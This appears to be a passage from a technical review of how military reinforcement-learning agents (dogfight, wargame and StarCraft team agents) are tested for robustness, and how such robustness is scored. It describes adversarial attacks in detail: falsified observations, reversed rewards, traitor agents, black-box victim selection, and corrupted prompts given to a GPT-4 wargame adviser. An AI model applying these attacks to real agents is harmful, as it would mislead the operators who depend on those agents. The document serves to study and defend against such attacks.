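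The agent was tested against the same 12 teams it had trained against. The result therefore shows that one policy can cope with 12 quite different styles after practising against them, but not how it would do against an unfamiliar team. Feng and colleagues also trained an agent against 11 of the teams. They could have tested it against the twelfth, but they report only average win rates from that training.

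In the experiments, the agent also needed more fights to improve when it faced more opponents. With six opponents, it passed a 70% average after about 5,000 fights, but with 11 or 12, it took about 50,000 fights to pass 60%.

### Opponents from the developers' own workshop

In most other studies, the developers supply the opponents. Lv and colleagues tested their agent in 120 fights against each of their ten scripted opponents, and it won over 70% of its fights against six of them. The other four included the three that used missiles or speed most aggressively: one fires both its missiles at the first chance, one closes at 1.2 times the agent's speed, and one fires a second missile within three seconds if the agent dodges the first.

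The remaining opponent patrols beyond 45 km and never comes forward to attack. The agent won 63% of those fights, fewer than a simpler learning agent did in Lv and colleagues' comparison. They report only win rates for these tests, so it isn't clear how many of the other fights were losses rather than draws.

Lv and colleagues wrote these ten opponents, which they present as unknown to the agent, by rebuilding the scripted expert it had faced in training. The opponents use the same kind of rules and the same set of engagement distances as that expert. An opponent with a different approach to combat would be a harder test.

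The evolving-pool agent also fought 1,000 simulated battles against each of four rival agents and had a clear advantage over all of them. The rivals used different learning algorithms but had practised against opponents from the same curriculum, so the test is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the agent's ability to handle new tactics.

The same researchers trained a version without the curriculum, against opponents of fixed difficulty. It had a high win rate in training, which they attributed to overfitting to a single strategy. They did not test it against other opponents, but Han and colleagues measured this kind of drop in performance in their eight-version test.

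Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning*, kept a pool of eight earlier policies and chose among them automatically. They tested the agent against a rule-based system and agents trained by other methods.

| Opponent | Agent won | Opponent won | Neither won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 41.7% | 16.2% | 42.1% |
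| Learning agent with a memory | 54.5% | 34.1% | 11.4% |
| Agent from prioritised self-play | 62.9% | 32.5% | 4.6% |
| Learning agent without a pool | 72.2% | 18.7% | 9.1% |

The pool-trained agent had its lowest win rate against the rule-based system, but it also lost to that system least often, because over 40% of those fights had no winner. It lost most often to the agent with a memory, about one fight in three. Even within a small pool, the worst case therefore depends on how the tester counts draws.

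### What an average over a pool can hide

If an enemy could choose which of the 12 contest entries to send against Feng and colleagues' agent, it would always send the one that does best against it, and the agent's win rate would be 21% rather than 78%. The enemy could also send something outside the 12, so the win rate could be even lower.

The average is more useful when opponents cannot choose in this way. Pilots who rarely meet an agent have little chance to learn its habits, and their styles vary much as those of contest entries do. But an equal average over 12 teams, or over ten scripts, assumes that each style is equally common among real opponents. If most real opponents fought like the two teams that usually beat the agent, the average would greatly overstate the agent's performance.

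The choice of opponent pool also affects comparisons. Han and colleagues' agent won 66% of its fights on average over all eight versions of the decision tree. Over only the four versions with self-protection, the same agent averaged 78%. A developer who writes the opponents can unintentionally shift the result in this way by giving them all the same cautious habits.

These studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Maolong Lv of Air Force Engineering University co-authored both of Han's papers, Chen and Song's, Wang and Ru's, and the opponent-learning study. Contests like the one Feng and colleagues used are a better source of opponents, because the teams have no reason to build entries that suit someone else's agent.

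### The missing exploiter

Some training methods include an opponent trained only to find the main agent's weaknesses. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes one such method, league training, for a simulated football game. The main agent trains continuously against a pool of opponents, with more games against those it cannot beat. An exploiter trains only against the newest version of the main agent. The exploiter restarts every generation, either from scratch or from a general pretrained policy, so that it can discover a different style of play. The paper suggests rewarding one exploiter for attack and another for defence, to test both sides of the main agent's game.

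The papers that introduced the air-combat pools do not describe any exploiter of this kind. No public Chinese study appears to train an opponent solely to beat a finished air-combat agent, though laboratories may have run such tests without publishing them.

Feng and colleagues came closest, training a separate agent against each of several fixed contest entries to analyse them before the main training. Two entries looked equally strong on the researchers' measures of skill, such as defence and teamwork, but the agent trained against one earned a reward of about 100, while the agent trained against the other reached only about 50. Feng and colleagues concluded that the entry that yielded the higher reward had an obvious loophole, which reinforcement learning is good at finding. They did not test their own agent this way.

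Training an adversarial policy against one of Han and colleagues' finished agents need not take much computing. Each of their training runs took about 11 hours on a desktop processor, and the agents overtook the decision tree after roughly a tenth of the run. The team has also published its simulator, so a tester could train the adversary there with the same eight manoeuvres and for the same length of time. The procedure would be the same for the five-a-side contest, but it would need far more computing.

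The tester would first need to set a realistic minimum height. Han and colleagues' simulator treats an aircraft as crashed only below 10 metres, so an exploiter could learn to fight at heights too low for any air force to accept.

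## Wargame agents and command decisions

A dogfight agent gets feedback on a turn within seconds, but an agent that commands one side in a wargame may make thousands of decisions before it gets any feedback on which road it chose for its tanks. By then, luck, hidden enemies and its other units have all affected the result. This delay also makes it hard for a tester to measure the effect of an attack on the agent.

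### What makes a wargame harder

In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023), Yin, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation compared wargames with games that AI programs had already learned to play well.

| Feature | Atari | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
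| Long series of decisions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No strategy beats all others | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Units that must cooperate | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| High chance and high risk | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row concerns chance in deciding combat, so poker gets a "no" despite its shuffled cards.

In a wargame, a side sees only what its units' range, the line of sight and the enemy's cover allow. The commander has to guess the rest and has little to check a false report against. Unlike a radar track, a report of an enemy tank platoon is more likely to be missing, out of date or about the wrong kind of unit than slightly inaccurate, so a small perturbation bound ε does not describe its likely errors.

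The two sides usually have different forces. In some scenarios where both fight for key points, red is weaker overall but scouts better, while blue has more tanks. This makes exploitability harder to measure. As in the game between runner and blocker, nobody knows the value of an unequal scenario, so an agent that loses 70% of its games as red may be playing red perfectly.

A tester can get around this by assigning sides at random, which makes the game fair and its value 0. Suppose an opponent trained to beat the agent wins 70% of its games as blue and 45% as red, and loses the rest. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent averages −0.4 as red and +0.1 as blue, or −0.15 overall, so its exploitability is at least 0.15. The method only works for an agent that can play both sides. Yin and colleagues also warn that self-play, which trains both sides in the same way, may leave the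 weaker side undertrained. If so, the weaker side's policy is the first place to look for weaknesses.

The rules set and adjust the strength of each attack, then use one dice roll to look up the result and another to correct it, so the same shot can destroy a squad, pin it down or do nothing. A destroyed unit never returns, and for expert players losing one often means losing the game. Luck also makes it harder to measure the effect of an adversarial attack on the agent, because chance partly decides who wins each game. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in win rate from 50% to 40%, a tester needs nearly 400 games with the adversarial attack and as many without it.

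A player makes about 150 decisions in a game of Go and thousands in a wargame. With Quan and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away is weighted at about 1/23,000 of its original value. This hampers a learned adversary as much as the agent, because the adversary has to work out which of its early actions harmed the agent.

Many wargame agents have no neural network to attack. When Yin and colleagues wrote, the great majority of agents in China's wargame contests followed rules that their developers had drawn from human players' experience. Gradient attacks do not work on such rules, but a false report could still mislead an agent by pushing some quantity across a threshold. An opponent could also exploit the rules by learning how the agent behaves, as Han and colleagues' dogfight agent learned its opponent's altitude rule. The published agents that did learn often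 played simplified scenarios, such as two tanks against two tanks.

The Institute of Automation's learning agent AlphaWar passed a Turing test in 2020 while playing professional-level opponents. Experts and players also rated its use of weapons, use of terrain, coordination, strategy and reaction speed. None of these ratings measures its performance under deliberate interference.

### Attacks in a commercial wargame

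Yuwei Chen, a researcher in China's aviation industry, has tested adversarial attacks in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022) describes Chen's simulation of an air raid. The blue side sent a reconnaissance drone to find an airfield, along with F-35 fighters to bomb it, and the red side defended it with F-22 fighters and ground-based air defences. In one run the drone's software recognised the target normally, and in the other the target carried an adversarial example, here a surface pattern meant to fool image-recognition software.

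| | Normal target | Disguised target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Mission abandoned |

Chen treats the time a strike takes as the sum of the durations of its steps, from finding the target to assessing the damage. By this calculation, slower detection and location account for nearly 18 of the 25 extra minutes.

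Chen simulated the disguise by lowering a software coefficient, which sets how well the drone recognises the target, from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a disguise worked that well, but not whether one would. It also has only one result for each condition, and because the coefficient was random, the results could vary widely from run to run.

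The attack affected the drone's perception but did not change how the commander made decisions. When the software failed to identify the building, the blue commander sent the drone closer, until it recognised the target from about three nautical miles and red's air defences shot it down. A commander who had used another sensor or called off the mission sooner might have lost less. The losses therefore depend partly on how this commander responded to poor information, and Chen did not vary that response.

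A later experiment came closer to testing the decision itself. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (2024), Chen and Chu used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to advise a human player flying a stealth drone against a defended command building. Whenever the situation changed significantly, they gave GPT-4 a screenshot and a written description and asked for the next move. It advised the player to approach with the radar off, fire from the edge of the weapon's range and then turn away, and the strike succeeded.

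The researchers then corrupted the written descriptions with tools designed to fool language models. They misspelled words, added strings of nonsense and changed distances from nautical miles to metres and millimetres. GPT-4 recovered the intended meaning, partly by using background knowledge of the Patriot missile's range, and gave much the same advice as before. Chen and Chu conclude that it resisted the attacks completely, although their abstract refers to the models' "susceptibility to misleading or hostile inputs".

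This attack falsified what the adviser observed, as in the state-adversarial model, but the errors were easy to spot, such as a Patriot range given in millimetres. An enemy would prefer errors that are not visible in the report, such as placing the battery 20 km from its true position or leaving out a second one. The test also covered only one scenario with two altered messages, and a human still flew the drone. It is reasonable evidence that typing errors do not confuse such an adviser, but little evidence of how the adviser would handle deception.

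### What the Chinese standard requires

*Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, covers the software in which such agents play. The standard, numbered T/CICC 31006, has been in force since November 2025. The Institute of Automation proposed it, and a test and training base of the National University of Defense Technology helped draft it. The stated uses are defence education, emergency drills and business games.

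The standard covers the testing of wargame systems, among other stages, but it does not require any test of an agent's robustness. It does not specify opponents that an agent must face, false observations that it must withstand or a minimum score. The requirements mostly concern the system around the agent, which has to keep logs, compile statistics on results and store enough data to replay a game exactly, including every order and combat result. The system also has to send each side only its own view of the battle. For algorithms, the standard refers to a companion document, T/CICC 31008, which would be a more natural place for rules about the agents themselves.

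Some of these requirements would still help a tester. The simulator accepts an optional seed for its random numbers. A tester who fixes the seed can play a game with and without an attack under the same dice rolls, at least until the two games diverge, and so needs fewer games to see a difference. Agents can also train at high speed without a network connection or display, which would be necessary for training an opponent to exploit a fixed agent.

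The standard also allows language models, which receive a written description and a picture of the battle. A separate program turns the model's written reply into orders the simulator can carry out. A tester would have to examine that program too, because a mistake in it could send the wrong unit to the wrong place even if the model's advice was sound.

### Teams of agents in StarCraft

Most published tests on groups of fighting units use StarCraft II, usually a set of small battles called the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. A separate agent controls each soldier, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. A central network scores the whole team's play during training, but in battle each agent decides alone from what its own soldier can see.

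Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams of cooperating agents in three ways. Most of the researchers were at Beihang University, and one was at an institute of CETC, the state-owned defence electronics group. They used two training algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX gives each agent a network that scores its own possible actions, and a mixing network combines the agents' scores into one for the team. MAPPO adjusts the agents' policies directly, guided by a central critic.

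The state test used the one-step gradient method to falsify the agents' observations, with ε = 0.05. The reward test interfered with training by reversing the sign of the largest 10% of the rewards in each game. The action test used an adversarial policy inside the team. The researchers froze the other agents' policies and trained one soldier, the traitor, to make its own team lose.

| Test | QMIX, 5 units a side | MAPPO, 5 units a side | QMIX, 11 units a side | MAPPO, 11 units a side |
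|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False observations | 9% | 66% | 0% | 31% |
| Reversed rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One traitor | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Each win rate comes from 32 games, so 6% is two wins, and the true rate behind a 0% could be as high as about 9%. The researchers write that false observations pushed win rates below 15%, which is true for QMIX, but MAPPO still won two thirds of its games on one map and nearly a third on the other.

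The reward test is the least relevant to a finished agent, because the attacker needs access to its training. It is also harsher than "10%" sounds, because the largest rewards come when enemies take damage or die, and reversing them punishes the agents for fighting. The agents learned to run away, and many games timed out with no winner.

The traitor hid behind its teammates while they fought, then walked forward and was killed once they were dead. Guo and colleagues point out that on a standard map ten trained marines beat 11 almost every time, so the loss of one marine's firepower cannot explain the defeat. The comparison is suggestive but not exact, because those ten had trained as a team of ten, whereas the marines in the test had trained with an eleventh who fought. Testing them with a motionless eleventh marine would have shown how much of the damage came from the traitor's behaviour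 and how much from its absence from the fight.

### Why one corrupted member can defeat a team

A small example shows how much can depend on one member. Two platoons can each attack or hold. The table gives the team's reward.

| | Second platoon attacks | Second platoon holds |
|---|---|---|
| First platoon attacks | +10 | −10 |
| First platoon holds | −10 | 0 |

A well-trained team always attacks and earns 10. If a false observation makes the second platoon hold, the first attacks alone and the team loses 10. The first platoon would do better to hold too, but it has learned to rely on its partner and may not notice in time that the partner is holding.

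The training methods can make matters worse. VDN, which is simpler than QMIX, adds the agents' individual scores to get the team's score. This cannot reproduce the table, because adding individual scores would give both diagonals the same total, and here they total 10 and −20. QMIX is more flexible, but each agent must still rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do, whereas in this table attacking is better than holding only if the partner also attacks. The central network can therefore score the agreed plan accurately but misjudge what happens when one agent departs from it, which is what an attacker tries to cause.

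A soldier's observation includes its teammates' distance, position and health, so a misled soldier can draw the others into situations they never met in training. Agents also often share one network, so a false observation that misleads one may mislead the rest.

On the other hand, a bad decision by one member does not necessarily harm the team. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made this the starting point of an attack that they published in 2023 at Tongji University in Shanghai. At every step the attack searches for the one or two agents whose mistakes would cost the team most, and for the worst action each could take. It starts with 400 random guesses and improves them by recombining them, with a rule that builds a new guess from three old ones:

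D_new = D₁ + 0.5 (D₂ − D₃)

To compare guesses, the attacker needs to know how well the team would do after a mistake. The central network from training predicts this poorly for the reason above, so Zhou and Liu trained a new one on games in which the agents sometimes acted at random. The attacker then uses a gradient step within ε = 0.1 to falsify the chosen agents' observations so that they take the chosen actions.

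The table gives the win rates of a QMIX team of eight units, which won 90% of its games without an attack.

| Attack | One agent at each step | Two agents at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94% | 94% |
| Learned adversary | 84% | 81% |
| One-step gradient | 65% | 13% |
| Several-step gradient | 61% | 19% |
| Critical agents | 32% | 0% |

The learned adversary was the strongest attack on single robots in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, but it did little better than random noise here. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the number of possible false observations, which grows exponentially with team size. They had also trained the adversary to attack every agent at once, so it may have been poorly suited to attacking only one or two.

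Choosing the critical agents mattered less when all the units were the same. When the attacks targeted one agent at a time in a team of eight marines, QMIX still won 84% of its games under the new attack and 77% under a rival method.

An attack on "one agent at each step" can choose a different victim every time, so the attacker needs access to the inputs of all eight agents. The traitor in the Beihang test is a better model of a single compromised unit, such as a captured vehicle.

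### A black-box attack on larger teams

The critical-agent attack uses the victims' own networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, dispensed with these in 2026. Most of the team works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software. Their attacker first records what the agents observe and do, and trains a substitute for each agent to imitate it. Another policy learns to choose one victim at each step and then the action that the victim should take, with the team's loss as its reward. Finally, the attacker looks for the false observation õ closest to the true observation o that would make the substitute take that action ã, by minimising

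‖õ − o‖ + max( max Z(a) − Z(ã), 0 )

where Z(a) is the network's score for action a, and the inner maximum covers every action except ã. If the substitute scores firing at 3 and retreating at 1, and the attacker wants a retreat, the second term starts at 2. Once the score for retreating catches up, the term is 0 and only the size of the change still counts. The result is a small change chosen for a particular purpose.

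| StarCraft team | Ordinary team: no attack | Ordinary team: attack | Protected team: no attack | Protected team: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mixed units | 100% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| 8 marines | 100% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| 24 close-combat units | 100% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 84% | 29% |

On the last map, the attacker falsified the observation of at most one of the 27 marines at each step, and the team still lost most of its games. Teams protected by training against varied attackers won hardly any more games under attack than the unprotected team, and slightly fewer when there was no attack.

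On the two largest maps, an attack on every agent at once did a little more damage than the new attack. Chen and colleagues describe the attack on every agent as the Beihang framework with random perturbations. Beihang's own state test used gradients, so the comparison may not show that framework at its strongest. A program that watches for unusual behaviour in a team also detected this attack far more reliably than the new one.

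The attack is black-box only in the sense that the attacker never sees the agents' networks. While preparing it, the attacker controls the simulated environment and can take over the agents' actions, and the policy that picks the victims observes the state of the whole battle. A laboratory testing its own team has this access, but an enemy probably would not. The false observations on the StarCraft maps also differed from the true ones by 0.12 to 0.19, more than the limits of 0.05 and 0.1 in the two earlier studies, if all three studies scaled observations the same way.

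### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

Protected teams may fail partly because protection against one kind of interference does not help against another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), led from Beihang, examined this in 82,620 experiments using simulated robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic lights and power networks instead of StarCraft. Each team faced 13 kinds of disturbance, of which six falsified observations, six altered the agents' actions and one changed the environment. The observation and action disturbances affected either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly.

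Teams that performed well without disturbances usually coped well with mild ones, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A team that withstood altered actions could still fail when its observations were false, and one that withstood small errors in every agent could fail when a single agent received large ones. MAPPO did better than another algorithm against false observations but worse against altered actions. Its advantage against false observations agrees with Beihang's StarCraft results, where MAPPO kept far more of its wins than QMIX did.

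Li and colleagues also separate robustness from resilience. They measure robustness by the reward a team earns while the disturbance continues. To measure resilience, they start the team from the situation the disturbance has produced, remove the disturbance and measure the reward it earns from there. For a wargame agent, this could mean feeding it false reports for an hour, until half its units are in the wrong place, then stopping them and measuring how well it plays. Because destroyed units do not return, an agent could recover well and still have too few units left to win.

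Changing only the training settings, such as the learning rate, raised robustness by an average of 35% and resilience by 60%. A robustness score therefore describes a particular trained team rather than the algorithm. Robustness also kept changing after normal performance had levelled off, and the researchers suggest saving the version that does best on all the measures together. A developer who does this should keep some attacks back for the final test, or the score will overstate the chosen version's robustness.

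Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, combined two attacks in a simple predator-prey game, falsifying observations and then altering the resulting actions. The combination did more damage than either attack alone, and defences designed for only one did not stop it.

### An American test of a commander

In all these team tests each soldier decides for itself, so there is no commander to attack. The nearest published comparison is *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), by Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues from Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratory. They trained one agent to direct a whole force on StarCraft II maps altered to resemble real terrain. In one scenario, written by army experts, an armoured force has to cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points. In the other, the force defends Fort Irwin in California.

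The agent observes a 256×256-pixel image of the map and 287 numbers describing the units and the state of the game. It commands five groups, made up of tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation. For each group in turn, it orders either no action or an attack towards one of nine areas of the map. With ten choices per group, there are 100,000 possible sets of orders for the force. In the riverbed scenario, the agent gains 10 points for each unit that crosses and for each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats or dies.

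The attacker intercepts the observations on their way to the agent and alters them with the one-step gradient method, using the agent's own network. This attacks the commander's policy directly, whereas Chen's disguised airfield stopped the commander's drone from recognising a target. Dabholkar and colleagues found that even small changes seriously harmed the agent. Partly trained agents seemed to resist them better than fully trained ones, which fits the Beihang finding that robustness and normal performance can diverge during training.

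The researchers suggest that an enemy could carry out such an attack by hacking battlefield sensors. But a hacked sensor would report a tank in the wrong place, whereas the gradient method slightly changes pixels all over the map. The test is therefore good evidence that the network is fragile, but weaker evidence of how false reports would affect it.

### How far do StarCraft results carry over?

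Wargame agents probably have similar weaknesses. StarCraft and wargames share four of the six features in Yin and colleagues' comparison, including hidden information and cooperation between units. Developers of Chinese wargame agents have also borrowed training methods from StarCraft programs, among them self-play and distributed reinforcement learning. The attacks exploit the agents' networks and their learned reliance on one another, neither of which depends much on a particular game's rules. The Institute of Software's attack also cut a team's win rate from 100% to 0% in two simulated football scenarios, which resemble a battle much less than a wargame does.

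The case against is that the small StarCraft battles leave out features of both the full game and wargames. The full game lasts for thousands of decisions, but these battles are single skirmishes against a built-in program, with rewards at every step for damage done. The sides are equal or nearly equal, and chance has little effect on the results of fire. Wargame units also take different lengths of time to carry out their orders. In a skirmish, a misled soldier can begin to correct its mistake at the next step, but a tank platoon sent down the wrong road may need many decisions to come back.

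These differences would not all shift the results in the same direction. Dice would hide part of an attack's effect, making the drop in win rate look smaller. Long orders would make each successful deception more harmful. Permanent losses matter less to the comparison than Yin and colleagues' table suggests, because the teams in these small StarCraft battles cannot replace dead units either, unlike players of the full game.

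The StarCraft tests are therefore a good reason to presume that a learned wargame agent is fragile until a test shows otherwise, but their win rates can't be used to estimate how often it would lose. The tests also use the wrong kind of error for a wargame. A soldier's observation includes the type of each unit nearby, usually coded as zeros and ones, and no scout could make a report that would shift such a code by 0.1.

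Researchers could try more suitable errors in a wargame simulator. With the interface in CICC's standard, a tester could delete an enemy unit from the agent's observation, move it several cells or report it ten minutes late, and then compare the scores with those from undisturbed games. To simulate a traitor, the tester would need only a program that replaces one unit's orders before they reach the simulator. A motionless unit could serve as the control, which the Beihang test lacked.

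## How robustness is scored

A robustness test, such as giving a wargame agent late reports or training an opponent against a dogfight agent, usually produces one result for each attacker or condition. A robustness score combines these results into one number, and the choice of formula can change which agent ranks highest.

In this invented example, agent A wins 70% of its fights against each of nine attackers and 5% against a tenth. Agent B wins 60% against each of the ten, and agent C wins 20%.

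| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 63.5% | 60% | 20% |
| Median win rate | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Average of the worst two | 37.5% | 60% | 20% |
| Worst result | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower number means steadier results. A has the best mean and median, B has the best low-end results, and B and C tie for steadiness.

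Researchers usually summarize robustness with a mean. Li and colleagues at Beihang, for example, averaged the reward over a range of disturbances. For changes to the environment itself, such as a robot's mass, they instead tried 50 random variations and reported the worst result.

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic analysis and optimization research on reinforcement learning evaluation metrics*, object to relying on any single metric. Their review, written at Chinese state-owned computing and information-security institutes, groups the field's metrics into five families: performance, the learning process, the policy, robustness and efficiency. They find that most studies depend too heavily on the reward per episode. An agent seeking a high score may take risks that no user would accept, and the total reward does not show how quickly the agent reached its goal or what resources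 it used. A dogfight agent's win rate, for example, does not show whether the agent lost one health point or 90 in a typical win.

### The drop in performance

The simplest robustness score is the share of its performance that an agent loses under attack:

D = (J₀ − J₁) / J₀

where J₀ is the agent's average reward or win rate without the attack and J₁ the same average with it. Because D is a percentage, it allows rough comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. The 34% to 54% that Zheng and colleagues reported for specially protected robots is a drop of this kind.

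An agent whose score drops less under attack can still be the worse choice if it started from a lower score. Andam and colleagues trained agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with RADIAL, one of the protections that Korkmaz tested, and with their own method, Advis. Under the strongest attack, the RADIAL agent's score fell 0.6%, from 4,054 to 4,028, and the Advis agent's fell 14%, from 4,781 to 4,111. The Advis agent still scored higher without an attack and slightly higher under the strongest one.

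The percentage drop also depends on where the reward scale starts. If an attack cuts an agent's average reward from 200 to 100, the drop is 50%. If the designers had added 1,000 points to every fight, the same behaviour would cut the reward from 1,200 to 1,100, a drop of 8%. Where rewards can be negative, the drop can exceed 100%, as it did when the learned adversary of 2021 cut the reward on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to −660. Win rates avoid this problem because zero wins means the same thing in every study, but they don't show whether the lost wins became draws or defeats.

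### Attack success rate

Studies of attacks often count the attacker's successes. In the runner's game, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 83.91%, the share of games in which the adversary stopped the victim. They score each game as 1 or 0, depending on whether the victim completed its task, because a real attacker would not know the detailed rewards from the victim's training. This score is easy to understand, but it does not distinguish a victim that barely survives from one that was never in danger.

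A success rate should also be compared with a baseline. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, so an adversary that wins 84% improves on that by about 37 percentage points.

When testing an agent with false observations, a tester can count only the fights that the agent would otherwise have won. Suppose an agent wins 80 of 100 fights, and the tester repeats them with the same random numbers but adds an attack. The agent wins 50 this time, including 45 of the original 80 and five that it lost before. Its win rate drops by 30 percentage points, or 37.5% of its original value. The attack overturns 35 of the 80 wins, a success rate of 44%. If the tester counts every fight the agent failed to win, the success rate is 50%. All four figures are correct, so a paper has to define the one it uses.

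Some measures score changes in an agent's actions rather than its results. *Robustness Assessment of Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic*, a Chinese study of a method in which several copies of an agent learn in parallel, calculates how far a disturbance shifts the policy's action probabilities in each state. It collects the shifts in a matrix and derives two scores from their skewness and sparseness, which generally describe how lopsided a set of numbers is and how far a few large ones dominate it. Such scores depend less on luck in individual games, but they do not measure harm. Zhang and colleagues' two-legged walker, for example, recovered from many large changes to its actions.

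### Win rate as a curve over ε

A single budget ε gives a single point, and a tester can instead plot the win rate W(ε) as the errors grow. Kong and colleagues did this for their two dogfight agents. To compare whole curves, a tester can take the average height up to the largest error:

A = (1 / ε_max) ∫ W(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The curve of win rate against sensor error is more useful than its average. An agent whose win rate fell in a straight line from 80% to 40% would average 60%, and so would one that held 80% for the first half of the range and then dropped to 40%. The second agent is much better if its sensors never produce the larger errors.

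Results at a single ε can be misleading about how much two methods differ. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Andam and colleagues' agent scored 47% more than an agent with Zhang and colleagues' penalty when ε was 0.05, 18% more at 0.075 and only 3% more at 0.1.

Each point on a curve is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. A larger budget ε allows every error that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack at the larger ε is at least as damaging. If a measured curve rises with ε by more than chance would explain, the attack at the larger ε was badly trained. Testers therefore need to train learned attackers afresh for each point, which takes a lot of computation.

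Researchers often choose ε by convention. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses 0.15, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.15 for four standard robots because earlier studies used those values. Sharing values makes the papers' results comparable, but an air-combat developer can't use them to judge how large a radar's errors might be.

### The worst result over a set of attackers

Against an enemy who can choose, the natural score is the lowest one:

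W_min = min (W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ)

where Wᵢ is the agent's win rate or reward against attacker i. The score depends on who is on the list. It can never be lower than the agent's true worst case, and for trained opponents it gives the same one-sided evidence about exploitability that a single adversary does.

Andam and colleagues' warning about testing with only a few attackers rests on an experiment they published in September 2026. They took agents trained with six different defences and attacked each with PA-AD, an attacker that learns which action would hurt the victim most and then uses the gradient to find a false observation that produces it. They tried 432 combinations of settings, such as how fast the attacker's networks learn and how much it explores. For each defence they listed the strongest 5%, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity:

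S = (number of combinations on both lists) / (number on at least one)

Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities between the six lists were low, so a tester has to run a new search for each agent.

The score also depends on the kind of attacker. One of the defended agents, a two-legged walker trained against a PA-AD attacker, scored 5,781 without an attack. Its lowest score was 4,701 against one family of learned attackers, 3,736 against another and 1,624 against a third. Testing with only the first family would have shown a loss of 19% instead of 72%.

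Testing the six defences across so many settings took about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot, or some 1,400 for each defence, which is less than a day on a 64-core server. Random search could reduce the computing time. Against one agent, Andam and colleagues compared a full grid of 144 settings with random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56. The best attackers in the larger samples came close to the grid's best, but none was stronger. These tests used small networks controlling simple robots, and a five-a-side air battle or a wargame would need far more computing for each attacker.

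Taking the minimum also biases the score downward. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 60% against each of 432 attackers, and the tester runs 100 fights against each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 432 measured win rates would be about 45%. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the apparently strongest attackers in new fights and reporting the second result. Running more fights per attacker also reduces the bias, and Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each attack.

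A mathematical guarantee would limit the damage from the other direction, by proving that no attacker within the budget can do worse than a certain amount. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the best-known guarantee, Zhang and colleagues' theorem from 2020. The correct constant is

α = 2 Rmax / (1 − γ)²

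which is 20,000 times the largest reward when γ is 0.99, compared with about 19,800 in the original. Their version also uses the average change in action probabilities over the states the agent visits, and not the largest change anywhere. This gives a tighter limit for an agent that is unstable only in rare situations. With a constant of this size, however, the limit is still very loose.

### The average of the worst few

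One freak result can decide the minimum. Conditional value at risk, a measure of financial losses that robustness researchers have borrowed, averages the worst results instead. If W₍₁₎ is the lowest result, W₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and α is now the share of attackers to include, then

CVaR_α = (W₍₁₎ + W₍₂₎ + … + W₍ₘ₎) / m, with m = αn

With ten attackers and α = 0.2, m is 2, so the score is the average of an agent's two worst results. Agent A's two worst results are 5% and 70%, which average 37.5%, while agent B's average 60%. The score approaches the mean as α approaches 1, and it equals the minimum when α is at its smallest.

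Andam and colleagues argue for such measures using five agents that each faced 432 PA-AD attacks. They considered one agent the most robust because it never failed catastrophically. A different agent had the best mean and median, but it failed catastrophically against some attackers. Their choice assumes that catastrophic failures matter most, which is reasonable when an enemy can search for them. If the attacks represented rare accidents, a user might sensibly choose the agent with the better average.

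The choice of α can also reverse a ranking. On the two-legged walker, Advis did better than Zhang and colleagues' penalty when the score covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and the penalty did better when it covered more. Andam and colleagues advise a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. They publish the score for several values of α, so readers don't have to accept the tester's choice.

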